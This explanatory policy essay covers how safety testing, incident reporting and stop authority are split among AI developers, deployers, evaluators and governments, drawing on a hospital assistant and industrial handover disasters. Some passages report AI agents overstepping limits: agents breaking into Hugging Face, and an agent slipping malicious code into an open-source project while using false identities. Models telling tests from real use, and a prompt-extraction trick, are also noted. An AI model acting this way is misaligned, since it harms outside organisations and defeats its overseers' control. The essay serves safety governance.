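# Dividing AI safety evaluation and incident handling among developers, deployers and government

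## The parties and the checks they share

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, errors and weaknesses. Incident handling means detecting, stopping, reporting and investigating what goes wrong when the system runs. For most modern systems, several organisations share this work. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, outside specialists test it, and governments set rules and occasionally step in. The safety chain is the ordered set of checks that must all happen before a system counts as adequately safe. Dividing it means deciding who performs each check, who is accountable for it, and who may act on a bad result.

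### One hospital assistant, from training to use

Duke University's health system, in North Carolina, runs a program called Scout inside its electronic patient records. A doctor types a question about one patient, and Scout searches the notes, laboratory results and medications and writes an answer that links every claim to its source. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built the program, but Scout uses OpenAI's GPT models, which Duke gets through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work at the institute, follows the system from trial to hospital-wide launch.

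OpenAI trained the models, tested them and decided to release them before Duke's part began. Duke then ran a randomised trial across seven specialties from September to December 2025. Clinicians finished their record-reading tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, accuracy met a standard fixed in advance, and reviewers who checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand found none fabricated. From January to April 2026 the hospital's information security office reviewed Scout. Testers tried to pull data from one patient's record into another's and failed. They did find that an early version relied entirely on the records system to control who could see which patient, and that a trick with substituted characters revealed more of Scout's hidden instructions than its builders intended. The institute fixed the problems, and the security office approved Scout on 3 April. Duke's compliance office and its committee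 for clinical algorithms confirmed on 27 April.

That same month, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task noticed that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The security review was not designed to catch such errors. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistakes. No faulty summary reached a patient's chart. Duke kept the model but changed its instructions, telling it to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. Duke added the rule to that task first and later to the instructions that govern every user's session.

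Scout opened to 8,306 staff accounts on 9 July 2026, and staff had to take a short course before using it. Checks continued after the launch and are stricter for prompts that more people can use. A clinician who saves a prompt for personal use must validate each answer herself. A prompt shared by six to twenty people needs at least 30 evaluated runs, with the results sent to the institute. A prompt available to all eligible staff gets continuing automated fact-checking, and major findings go to the hospital's governance body. Only two of 752 saved prompts had passed that last stage by early August, and nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

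Nearly a third of US hospitals have added generative AI to their patient record systems, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). Scout is an unusually well-documented example of this arrangement.

### What each party knows, can change and can stop

The **developer** is the organisation that trains a model and controls its weights (the numbers that training produces) or the main point of access to it. For Scout that is OpenAI; EU law uses the word "provider". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers understand their models' limits and known ways of failing, but not how the models will be used. A developer can retrain a model or put filters around it. It can also cut off access, though this can affect more users than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department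 ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. A hospital that relied on one of them would have lost it even if its own checks had gone well. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

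A **deployer**, such as Duke, uses a model or builds it into a product, for its own purposes or for its customers. The term is used inconsistently, which causes confusion. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the business that uses it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes between model providers, system providers and deployers. Under that scheme, an institution like Duke would probably be both a system provider and a deployer.

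A deployer knows the setting, including the patients, the staff and the shorthand in the notes, but often cannot inspect the model. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the business at the end of the supply chain. Companies may keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; the company that created the risk may not know it did; or the risk may arise only when separately made parts work together. Duke's dose error looks like an example of the third. The deployer can change instructions, data sources, permissions and training, and it can switch off its own product, but this does not stop the same model from running elsewhere.

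An **outside evaluator** is a company, institute or government body that tests a model it did not develop. What it learns depends on its access. METR, an independent evaluator of advanced models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of cases in which AI agents (systems that act on their own toward a goal) misbehaved. On that list, 21 entries come from reports that Anthropic published alongside its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept quiet about or failed to catch. An evaluator can redesign its own tests and halt its own runs, but it usually has no power over a model's release.

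**Governments** have two roles. A regulator makes or enforces rules, gets most of its information from companies, and can sometimes order a stop, as in June. A government body can also act as an outside evaluator, as the UK's AI Security Institute does when it tests models.

The **affected party** is a person or organisation that an AI system harms or intrudes on, and that has no part in testing or using the system. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. It disclosed the breach on 16 July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed only on 21 July that its own agents had done it during an internal test. Hugging Face saw the effects and could secure its own systems, but it could not stop the agents themselves. TechRadar's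 *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security vendor, points out that laboratories can see what their agents said or called, but only the organisation receiving those calls can see what they did.

### Evaluations, incidents and near misses

Before release, a developer or evaluator tests a model on set tasks or has people attack it to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. After release, the checks are field tests in real settings and continuous monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Even a sound result may not hold, because the system may perform worse after a model update or meet a clinical situation that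 nobody tested.

In May 2026, when Scout was already in limited use, the Duke institute found that Scout could write an answer with no evidence behind it if a component failed midway through a search. Two automated tests for that fault now run before every new version goes live. The institute also logs each use of a saved prompt, with the response and its citations, so that it can retest when the model changes and trace which users a defect reached.

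The OECD defines an **incident** as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to some 9,000 recorded cases, including one from November 2024 in which a Google chatbot told a student to die. A **near miss** does no harm but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, as when clinicians caught a wrong dose before it reached a chart.

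A **control incident** is narrower and newer. Three US agencies defined it in October 2026, in voluntary guidance that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises: one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July supply an example. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and one of them tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. (The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards on purpose, so this is no failure rate for ordinary products.)

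The categories therefore overlap. The UK case was both a control incident and, measured by harm, only a near miss. The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, so it excludes cases where an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden text, because the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. That makes sense for studying why agents depart from their orders, but TechRadar's contributor objects that it leaves a blind spot for the affected organisation, which has suffered an intrusion either way.

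### Doing a check, answering for it, acting on it

People often call a party "responsible" for a check without saying which of three separate roles they mean. The party may carry out the check, be accountable for it (that is, have to answer for it if it was missing or bad), or have the authority to act on the result, for instance by holding back a release.

Courts and tribunals have had to distinguish doing the work from being accountable for it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, and held the airline accountable for what the chatbot said. The party that does the work can also be accountable. In the same year, a US court let a claim proceed alleging that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants,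 had acted as the employer's agent.

A government agency can be assigned a check without the authority or capacity to make it effective. A US framework under discussion in June 2026 would require a government evaluation before each frontier release, but the evaluator could not block deployment, and the developer could ship if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* likewise argues that a channel for incident reports does not give the recipient any capacity to respond. The Forum is an association of the large developers, which have an interest in how far reporting duties extend,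 but it is clearly right on this point.

Stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test, a training run or a deployed system, also requires the technical means to do so. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical ability for physical harms and for agents. The proportions are rough because they rest on the models' judgements about what could have happened, but they suggest that better technical means of stopping systems would solve only part of the problem.

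One way to keep the three separate is to assign named people to them before a test begins. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes that the developer name an accountable owner for each evaluation and that the outside evaluator name an owner for the test environment. A security lead would have the authority to stop the test, and an incident lead would handle notification and evidence. The proposal has no record of use yet.

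The same distinction separates delegation from full transfer. A developer that hires a firm to run its tests has delegated the work but remains accountable for the tests. In a full transfer, the work, the accountability and the authority all move. If Duke sold Scout to a software company, the buyer would need the logs, the automated tests and the power to switch the system off, and it would have to confirm that it now held the duty. That confirmation is called acceptance, and the transfer of the duty is called a handoff. If one side believes it has transferred a check and the other believes it is only helping, the check can go undone.

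### Who acts at each step

The table is an interpretation of practice in late 2026, and legal duties vary by jurisdiction. "Acts" means the party usually performs the step, "helps" means it supplies evidence or labour, and "open" means its role is disputed or varies from case to case. A dash means the party usually has no part.

| Step | Developer | Deployer | Outside evaluator | Government | Affected party |
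|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan tests | Acts | Acts (own use) | Helps | Open | – |
| Run tests | Acts | Acts (own use) | Helps | Open | – |
| Judge results | Acts | Acts (own use) | Open | Open | – |
| Release | Acts | Acts (own product) | – | Open | – |
| Monitor | Acts | Acts (own use) | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Stop | Acts | Acts (own use) | Open | Open | Acts (own systems) |
| Report | Acts, unevenly | Open | Open | Receives reports | Open |
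| Investigate | Acts | Open | Helps | Open | Helps |
| Restart | Acts | Acts (own use) | Open | Open | Open |

Monitoring is the least contested of these checks. Regulations and standards mostly assign it to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), while users, auditors, researchers and incident databases contribute information those organisations miss.

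Reporting is much patchier. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. These filings are written for investors, so the figure excludes anything companies told regulators privately. At a workshop with more than 400 participants held by the US standards agency NIST, responders also said they need clear responsibilities across vendors and partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

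Government has the most open cells, and most of them stem from judging results. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Governments have intervened anyway. One case is the June order to Anthropic, whose legal basis remains unpublished. In another, OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, a delay Perez traces to voluntary agreements.

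Restarting has received the least attention. Under the October guidance, organisations should verify containment, document the remaining risk they accept, and resume only when their own leadership is satisfied. Anthropic's two models came back in stages, and fully on 1 July, after the company trained a filter against the bypass that the government cited. Hugging Face is harder to place in the table because there is no settled rule on whether a company should have any say in when another company's agents run again after they have broken into its systems.

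## How a change of hands loses or keeps a check

Safety checks can survive a change in who is responsible for them. Hospitals change shifts every day, and aircraft pass from one controller to the next throughout a flight, nearly always without harm. Still, accident inquiries keep tracing disasters back to a handover, and they describe a few recurring failures. The outgoing party leaves something out, or each side assumes that the other is checking. The receiver takes on the duty before it has the power to act on it, lacks the skill to perform it, or has a commercial reason to do less of it. Some checks are assigned to nobody because the people who divided the work never listed them. Most accidents involve several of these failures at once.

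### Piper Alpha: the valve nobody mentioned

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental. On the evening of 6 July 1988, an explosion and a series of fires destroyed it, and 167 people died. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry.

The platform had two pumps, one on duty and one spare, that injected condensate, a flammable liquid, into the oil export line. That day the crew had taken the spare out of service for repair. Maintenance workers had also removed its relief valve, which protects against excess pressure, and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal plate. Each job had its own permit, the form that authorises maintenance and warns operators that equipment is out of use. The valve job ran past the end of the shift, so the supervisor suspended its permit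 until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators that the job was unfinished.

At the shift change, the crews discussed the pump repair, but nobody mentioned the valve or recorded it in the control room or maintenance log. The two permits did not refer to each other. According to Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, an operator would also have struggled to find the valve permit, because staff filed suspended permits in the safety office by trade and not by location. The valve belonged one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away. When the duty pump failed at about 21:45 and would not restart, the operators knew only that the spare was awaiting a repair that had not begun, so starting it was reasonable. Probably as little as 30 kg of condensate escaped through the loose plate before igniting.

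Occidental's rules required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the site and sign off each permit together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at sign-off time, so maintenance staff got used to signing alone and leaving the form behind. An acceptance step that needs the receiver's attention at the busiest moment of the day is likely to be skipped too. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems, and managers took the lack of bad news as evidence that all was well.

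The company had a warning in September 1987, when a rigger died on the platform after a night shift improvised a lifting job without a further permit and without information it needed from the day shift. In a speech marking the disaster's thirtieth anniversary, Lord Cullen recalled that the company's inquiry into that death did not examine the quality of the handover between the lead maintenance workers. The company had no set procedure for handovers and barely monitored them.

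A second failure that night involved two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which fed oil into the same export line as Piper Alpha. Their managers knew that Piper Alpha had a problem and assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, but the first explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications. Tartan began to stop its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00, an hour after the explosion. Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting the gas lines earlier would have made almost no difference, because the gas could not escape quickly enough, but that shutting the oil lines earlier probably would have helped, because the oil fed a fire beneath the gas pipes. The managers had taken the lack of instructions as permission to continue. If the rule had been to stop on losing contact with a burning platform, they would not have needed instructions. On Piper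 Alpha, 81 people died in the crew quarters while they waited for instructions.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2025) found that someone had permanently altered a drain line in a ship's steam system without approval or documentation. The alteration was missing from the risk assessments and from the handover between chief engineers. A better handover form would not have helped much, because a form can include only what somebody has recorded or remembers.

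### Hatfield: a railway divided by contract

On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed at 185 km/h near Hatfield, north of London, when a rail full of fatigue cracks broke up beneath it. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Railtrack, a private company, had owned the track since the government broke up British Rail, the national railway. The contractor Balfour Beatty maintained the track.

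According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), inspection had identified the rail at Hatfield as being in poor condition before the accident, and the railway should have replaced it or slowed the trains, but nobody acted on the warning. The Board asked Railtrack to specify who was responsible for imposing speed limits on badly worn track. It also asked Railtrack to check its contracts for perverse incentives, to gain access to basic information such as the number of track defects, and to keep that information when one contractor replaced another. It wanted safety-critical information to reach contractors without a lengthy contract amendment first. Recommendations are weaker evidence than findings, since a board may recommend something that did not cause the accident, but these cover nearly every way a check can be lost between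 two companies.

In an older case that Cullen cites, ferry captains also had a duty without the matching authority. They were responsible for sailing safely, but head office decided what equipment they had. After several ferries had sailed with their bow doors open, captains asked head office to fit indicator lights. Managers ignored and mocked the requests. In 1987 one of the company's ferries, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sailed with its doors open and sank. The company fitted lights to its remaining ships within days.

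Railtrack's problem was more a lack of skill. It remained accountable for track quality and audited its contractor, but it had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors along with the work. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes interviews from the official final report of 2006. One Railtrack manager could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. Another, responsible for quality standards, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although his job description required excellent knowledge of engineering safety. An audit provides little check when the auditors cannot judge the work.

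Some checks had no owner. Railways grease the wheels on curves to limit wear and reduce the forces that crack rails. Kemp writes that after privatisation it was unclear whether the train operators or the track owner should maintain the greasing equipment, and after the crash a large proportion of it was found to be broken. Under British Rail, all departments could consult a technical centre that had studied this type of cracking in the 1970s, and the chairman answered for the safety of the whole system, but after privatisation nobody did. Cullen describes a similar problem at London Underground. Earlier fires had led to proposals to clean the escalators better and replace their wooden parts, but apparently nobody "owned" the proposals, and in 1987 a dropped match set fire to an escalator at King's Cross station.

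People still disagree about how much the division was to blame. The 2006 report identified the underlying causes as Balfour Beatty's poor inspection and maintenance and Railtrack's poor management of its contractor. Kemp blames the privatisation, which moves attention towards the politicians. He declares an interest, having been engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive. The Independent's *Balfour Beatty fined £10m for Hatfield disaster* reports that the sentencing judge rated the contractor two or three times as culpable as Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, and also called the separation of track ownership from maintenance indefensible. These views are compatible, because the contractor did bad work and the division left the owner unable to see how bad it was.

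Network Rail took maintenance back in-house and renewed far more track than Railtrack had, but public subsidy also rose by 200%, so the improvement may be due to the money rather than to keeping the check within one organisation. Then in February 2007 an express derailed on faulty points (the movable rails that switch a train between tracks) at Grayrigg in Cumbria, killing one passenger and injuring nearly 90 people. A planned inspection should have found the fault. The Independent (2008) reports that the track section manager had agreed to include that stretch in his own inspection but forgot, and that the records wrongly showed the work as done. By then the same company owned and maintained the track, and a named person had accepted the check, but it was still lost because no one noticed that he had not carried it out.

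### The arithmetic of repeated handoffs

As an illustration, suppose a warning must pass through six handoffs before it reaches someone who can act on it, for example from a tester to a release manager, then to a deployer's security team, and so on. Suppose each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving the warning. If the handoffs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all six preserve it is 0.95^6, or about 73.5%. More than a quarter of warnings would be lost, even though each handoff is fairly reliable.

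With a confirmation step, the receiver repeats the warning back and the sender compares it with what she meant. HPOG's *Human Factors*, guidance for the oil and gas industry, calls for such feedback so that the sender knows the message has arrived and made sense. If confirmation catches 80% of losses, the chance of losing the warning at each handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and the warning gets through all six handoffs 94.1% of the time. In general, with n handoffs, a probability p of preserving the warning at each one and a confirmation step that catches a share c of losses, the warning gets through with probability (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)) to the power n.

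| Illustrative chain | Chance the warning survives |
|---|---|
| Six handoffs at 95% | 73.5% |
| Three handoffs at 95% | 85.7% |
| Six handoffs at 95%, with confirmation | 94.1% |
| Five confirmed handoffs and one at 70% | 66.6% |
| Six confirmed handoffs, with a 10% chance that everyone shares a false assumption | 84.7% |

On these numbers, confirming every handoff helps more than removing half of them. Thirty confirmed handoffs would preserve a warning about as well as six unconfirmed ones. But one poor handoff undoes the benefit, so an average quality score for a chain's handoffs is of little use.

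The last row is the most troubling because confirmation cannot fix it. If there is a 10% chance that all parties share a belief that makes the warning look harmless, the survival rate cannot exceed 90%, however often they repeat the message.

Cullen's account of the 2010 blowout at the Macondo well, which the rig *Deepwater Horizon* was drilling, shows how a check can be lost when work changes hands. Engineers had plugged the well with cement and declared the job a success. They did not evaluate the cement separately because they assumed a later pressure test would reveal a bad seal. The drillers who ran that test assumed the cement was good and saw the test as routine confirmation. After the third attempt, the pressure rose to 1,400 psi, a clear failure, but the drillers kept testing and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves that the well was sealed.

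The well nominally had two checks, but each team relied on the other's. If each check independently missed one bad well in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred, but if the second team always deferred to the first, they would still miss one in ten. A read-back would not have helped, since the drillers could have repeated "the cement job succeeded" word for word without checking it. Certification can fail in the same way when the certifier relies on the maker's assumptions, as the US regulator did with Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react on the 737 MAX.

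### I-PASS: counting errors in ordinary handovers

An inquiry works backwards from a disaster, so it cannot show how often the same omission does no harm. Hospitals can count errors in everyday work. Their best-known handover routine is I-PASS, a mnemonic for five steps that *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, sums up the case, names the tasks still to do, and warns what might go wrong and how to respond. Finally, the incoming doctor restates the case in her own words. This is acceptance as defined earlier, and it also lets the outgoing doctor notice anything that has gone missing.

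A 2014 study by Starmer and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared errors before and after hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff method among residents (doctors in training). Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm from care) fell by 30%, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the routine's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those hospitals in the meantime, including any extra care people took because researchers were watching them. The hospitals also introduced the mnemonic as part of a wider package, so the result does not isolate the effect of the receiver's restatement. The 23% covers all medical errors, many of which have nothing to do with shift changes, so it does not measure the share of lost warnings that a confirmation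 step catches.

A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found no significant difference in readmission, infection, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients admitted before the change and 972 admitted six months after it. Yet of the 54 staff who answered a survey, 70% thought communication and safety had improved, and 96% wanted the tool to be compulsory for new trainees. I expect readmissions and infections to depend much more on the surgery and the patient than on a shift change, so the study may have been unable to detect an effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat staff approval as proof that patients are safer.

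### Air traffic control: the giver stays responsible

When one air traffic controller hands an aircraft to another, the first stays responsible for it until the second accepts it, so the aircraft always has a controller. If a message is lost, the first controller is still responsible and knows that no one has accepted the aircraft. On Piper Alpha, the supervisor could return a permit and go off shift. Under the controllers' rule, he would have remained answerable for the open pipe until an operator confirmed taking it on.

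Kemp points out that aviation is very safe although many separate organisations manage the aircraft, airports and air traffic control. He concludes that separation is not hazardous in itself and that how an industry manages it matters. His observation covers aviation as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the safety comes from the transfer rule.

The rule is also easier to follow in a control room than elsewhere. Both controllers have similar training and can see the same aircraft, and the receiver can answer within seconds. An AI developer may pass a model to thousands of deployers, many of whom it has never spoken to. The rule also requires that the giver still exists and can act, which may not be true of a bankrupt company. The part that carries over most easily is the default that a check stays with the giver until someone else accepts it.

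### When a new party sees more

A change of hands can plausibly make a system safer, because people who work with a hazard for long enough may stop seeing it. Cullen gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Over 22 years, managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue, and they were not unduly alarmed even by one unlike any they had seen before. A newcomer hasn't grown used to the problem and may ask why anyone tolerates it.

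A handoff is nearly always worth making when the outgoing team knows little about the system's faults, but it needs care when that team knows most of them. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system has 100 faults and the handoff preserves 95% of what the outgoing team knows. If that team knows 90 faults, about 85 or 86 reach the new team, which must then find more than about 31% of the faults it wasn't told about to know of more than the outgoing team did. If the outgoing team knows only 50, the new team has to find just over 5% of the rest. If confirmation cuts the loss to 1%, the threshold in the case with 90 known faults falls from 31% to about 8%.

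The new party also has to examine the evidence itself and know how to do so. The drillers at Macondo were a different team running a different test, but they started from the cement engineers' conclusion. It is safer to give the new party the raw evidence before the conclusion.

The newcomer also needs enough information to recognise what is odd. The National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) recounts how Rae, an electrician who survived, landed on Piper Alpha with 16 other crew members on the day of the disaster. They received no safety induction and went to bed so they could work the night shift.

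Piper Alpha also had government inspectors to bring a fresh eye. Hansard (1990) records the energy secretary telling Parliament that his department had regularly inspected the platform and found deficiencies, some of which led to prosecution. Cullen criticized the inspection system for paying too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. The inspectors focused on the platform itself, although the danger lay largely in how people ran it.

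The government accepted his proposal that operators write a safety case, a full assessment of their hazards and controls, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. It also planned to move offshore regulation and its specialist staff to the Health and Safety Executive. Moving the staff with the duty avoids the mistake that left Railtrack auditing work it did not understand.

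### A five-part test for any handoff

These cases suggest five questions to ask before a check changes hands. We can illustrate them by imagining that the hospital sells Scout, Duke's record-search program, to a software company.

1. Is there a named receiver? A check needs a person or a post, and on Piper Alpha it went to a desk. The buyer of Scout would name whoever runs the automated tests for searches that fail midway.
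2. Has the receiver accepted? It should restate the duty in its own words and show that it has people able to perform it. Scout's buyer should be able to explain why the program must copy medication doses word for word and never calculate them.
3. Has the evidence passed on? That means the logs, the known faults, the informal workarounds and the reasons for each rule, as well as the verdict. If the buyer received only the security office's approval, it would never learn about the dose errors.
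4. Has the stop authority passed on? The receiver must be able to halt the system without asking the giver, and it should try this before it needs to. At Hatfield even the power to slow a train needed clearer assignment.
5. Is there a fallback if the receiver fails? Someone has to notice when a check does not happen, and the default should then be safe. Duke might keep control until the buyer has produced several complete sets of test results, and Scout could switch off if later results stop arriving.

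An outside authority applies its own test to some transfers, as the US nuclear regulator does before a plant's licence moves to a new owner. Most handoffs have no outside check, so the two parties must question each other.

The test can miss bad incentives. A contractor can name a manager, accept the duty, receive every record and have the power to stop trains, yet still lose money on each repair under its contract. The resulting pressure to avoid repairs builds month by month after the handoff, so questions asked on the day can't reveal all of it. The parties can at least check the contract for this incentive beforehand, as the Hatfield board recommended, and ask the five questions again whenever the contract, the staff or the system changes.

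## Deciding who tests what before release

Someone must be responsible for a safety check before it can be safely handed to anyone else. Before a release, that means deciding who tests the model. It makes more sense to choose a tester for each risk than to make one choice between companies and governments, which is how people tend to argue about it. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) carries several risks that have little to do with each other, and the best tester for one can be useless for another. A developer's engineers can work out whether a model cheats on programming tasks, but unless they have security clearances, they can't lawfully check whether it has described a working nuclear weapon, because the facts needed to mark the answer are secret.

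### What a tester needs

Six things matter: skill, access to the model, secret knowledge, independence, speed, and the power to act on a bad result.

Testers need to understand both the model and the hazard. Duke's security testers knew how to attack Scout, but it took clinicians to notice that it misread doses. The access testers need depends on the question. Testing the public version of a model shows what its filters let through. Finding out what the model could do for someone who got past the filters requires a version without them, and finding out whether it hides its behaviour probably requires training records and internal logs as well.

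Test questions need to be kept secret, as hazards do, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well. For this reason, the US government's AI testing centre and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, kept private the 600 questions in DualChem, a chemistry test they built together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale is a skilled tester but not a fully independent one, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

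These needs conflict. The developer has the most access and the least independence. A classified test can draw on the best knowledge of weapons, but outside scientists cannot check it. A tester with the power to block a release will sometimes delay a harmless one.

Some of the six are requirements, because a tester without the necessary secrets or the right version of the model cannot do the test, however honest it is. Independence and speed are matters of degree, so a planner can give up some of one to get more of the other. The tester does not need the power to act, as long as someone who has it gets the result in time.

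### Five kinds of tester

**The developer tests its own model.** It knows the system best and can start during training, when faults are easiest to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that a model used only inside a company can cross a dangerous threshold before the public can use it. An outside tester who arrives a month before launch is too late to catch that. The main objection is that the developer judges its own work while competitors are releasing theirs. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes company emails, first reported by the New York Times, in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing. The testing went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

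**A paid outside evaluator tests the model.** A specialist firm or institute that tests several developers' models can notice when one is unusual. But the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and decides how much time and access it gets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

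Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a public authority license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. If a private body were negligent, the authority could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Private bodies can hire faster and rewrite standards more often than a legislature can. The objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, which would give certifiers a reason to relax their standards. The threat of revocation is meant to prevent this, but the authority would first have to notice the lax certification, ideally before an accident exposed it.

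**Auditors with deep access verify the developer's claims.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check whether a company's safety claims are true and its practices meet a standard. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length and scope to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. Such an auditor can find out that a company skipped a test or tested a different version from the one it released, which no test of the finished model would show. Auditors may still be lenient if the company they audit pays them, as when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books despite having deep access to them.

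The government can test AI systems itself before release. It has classified information about weapons, takes no fee from the developer, and can pass results to officials with the legal power to act on them. But its testing agency may lack the capacity to keep up with the companies it tests, and the government may bury a safety finding or use it for another purpose for political reasons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a hybrid in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessing while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already work on military AI and cybersecurity in secure buildings. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend financially on the Defense Department rather than on developers. Adding an assessor also takes time, as the proposal acknowledges.

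The division below is a judgement, based on applying the six needs to the five risks in ARI's plan and to the everyday errors that worry hospitals. A country with a weak testing agency would reasonably choose differently.

| Risk | Main tester | Second check | Deciding need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Government | Developer | Secret knowledge |
| Offensive hacking | Developer and government together | Outside evaluator | Skill, speed |
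| Automated AI research | Developer | Deep-access auditor | Access to internal use |
| Deception and loss of control | Developer | Deep-access auditor | Access to logs and training |
| Large-scale manipulation | Outside evaluator | Government | Independence |
| Errors in one job, such as misread doses | Deployer | Outside evaluator | Knowledge of the setting |

### What the United States does now

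The government's tester is a small centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until a recent renaming. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024 and that CAISI had since renegotiated them, so five developers have agreements.

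The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which gives CAISI the access it needs to evaluate national security risks. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The announcement describes "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release.

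If the count of 40 evaluations began with the 2024 agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which carries Associated Press reporting, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems run, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

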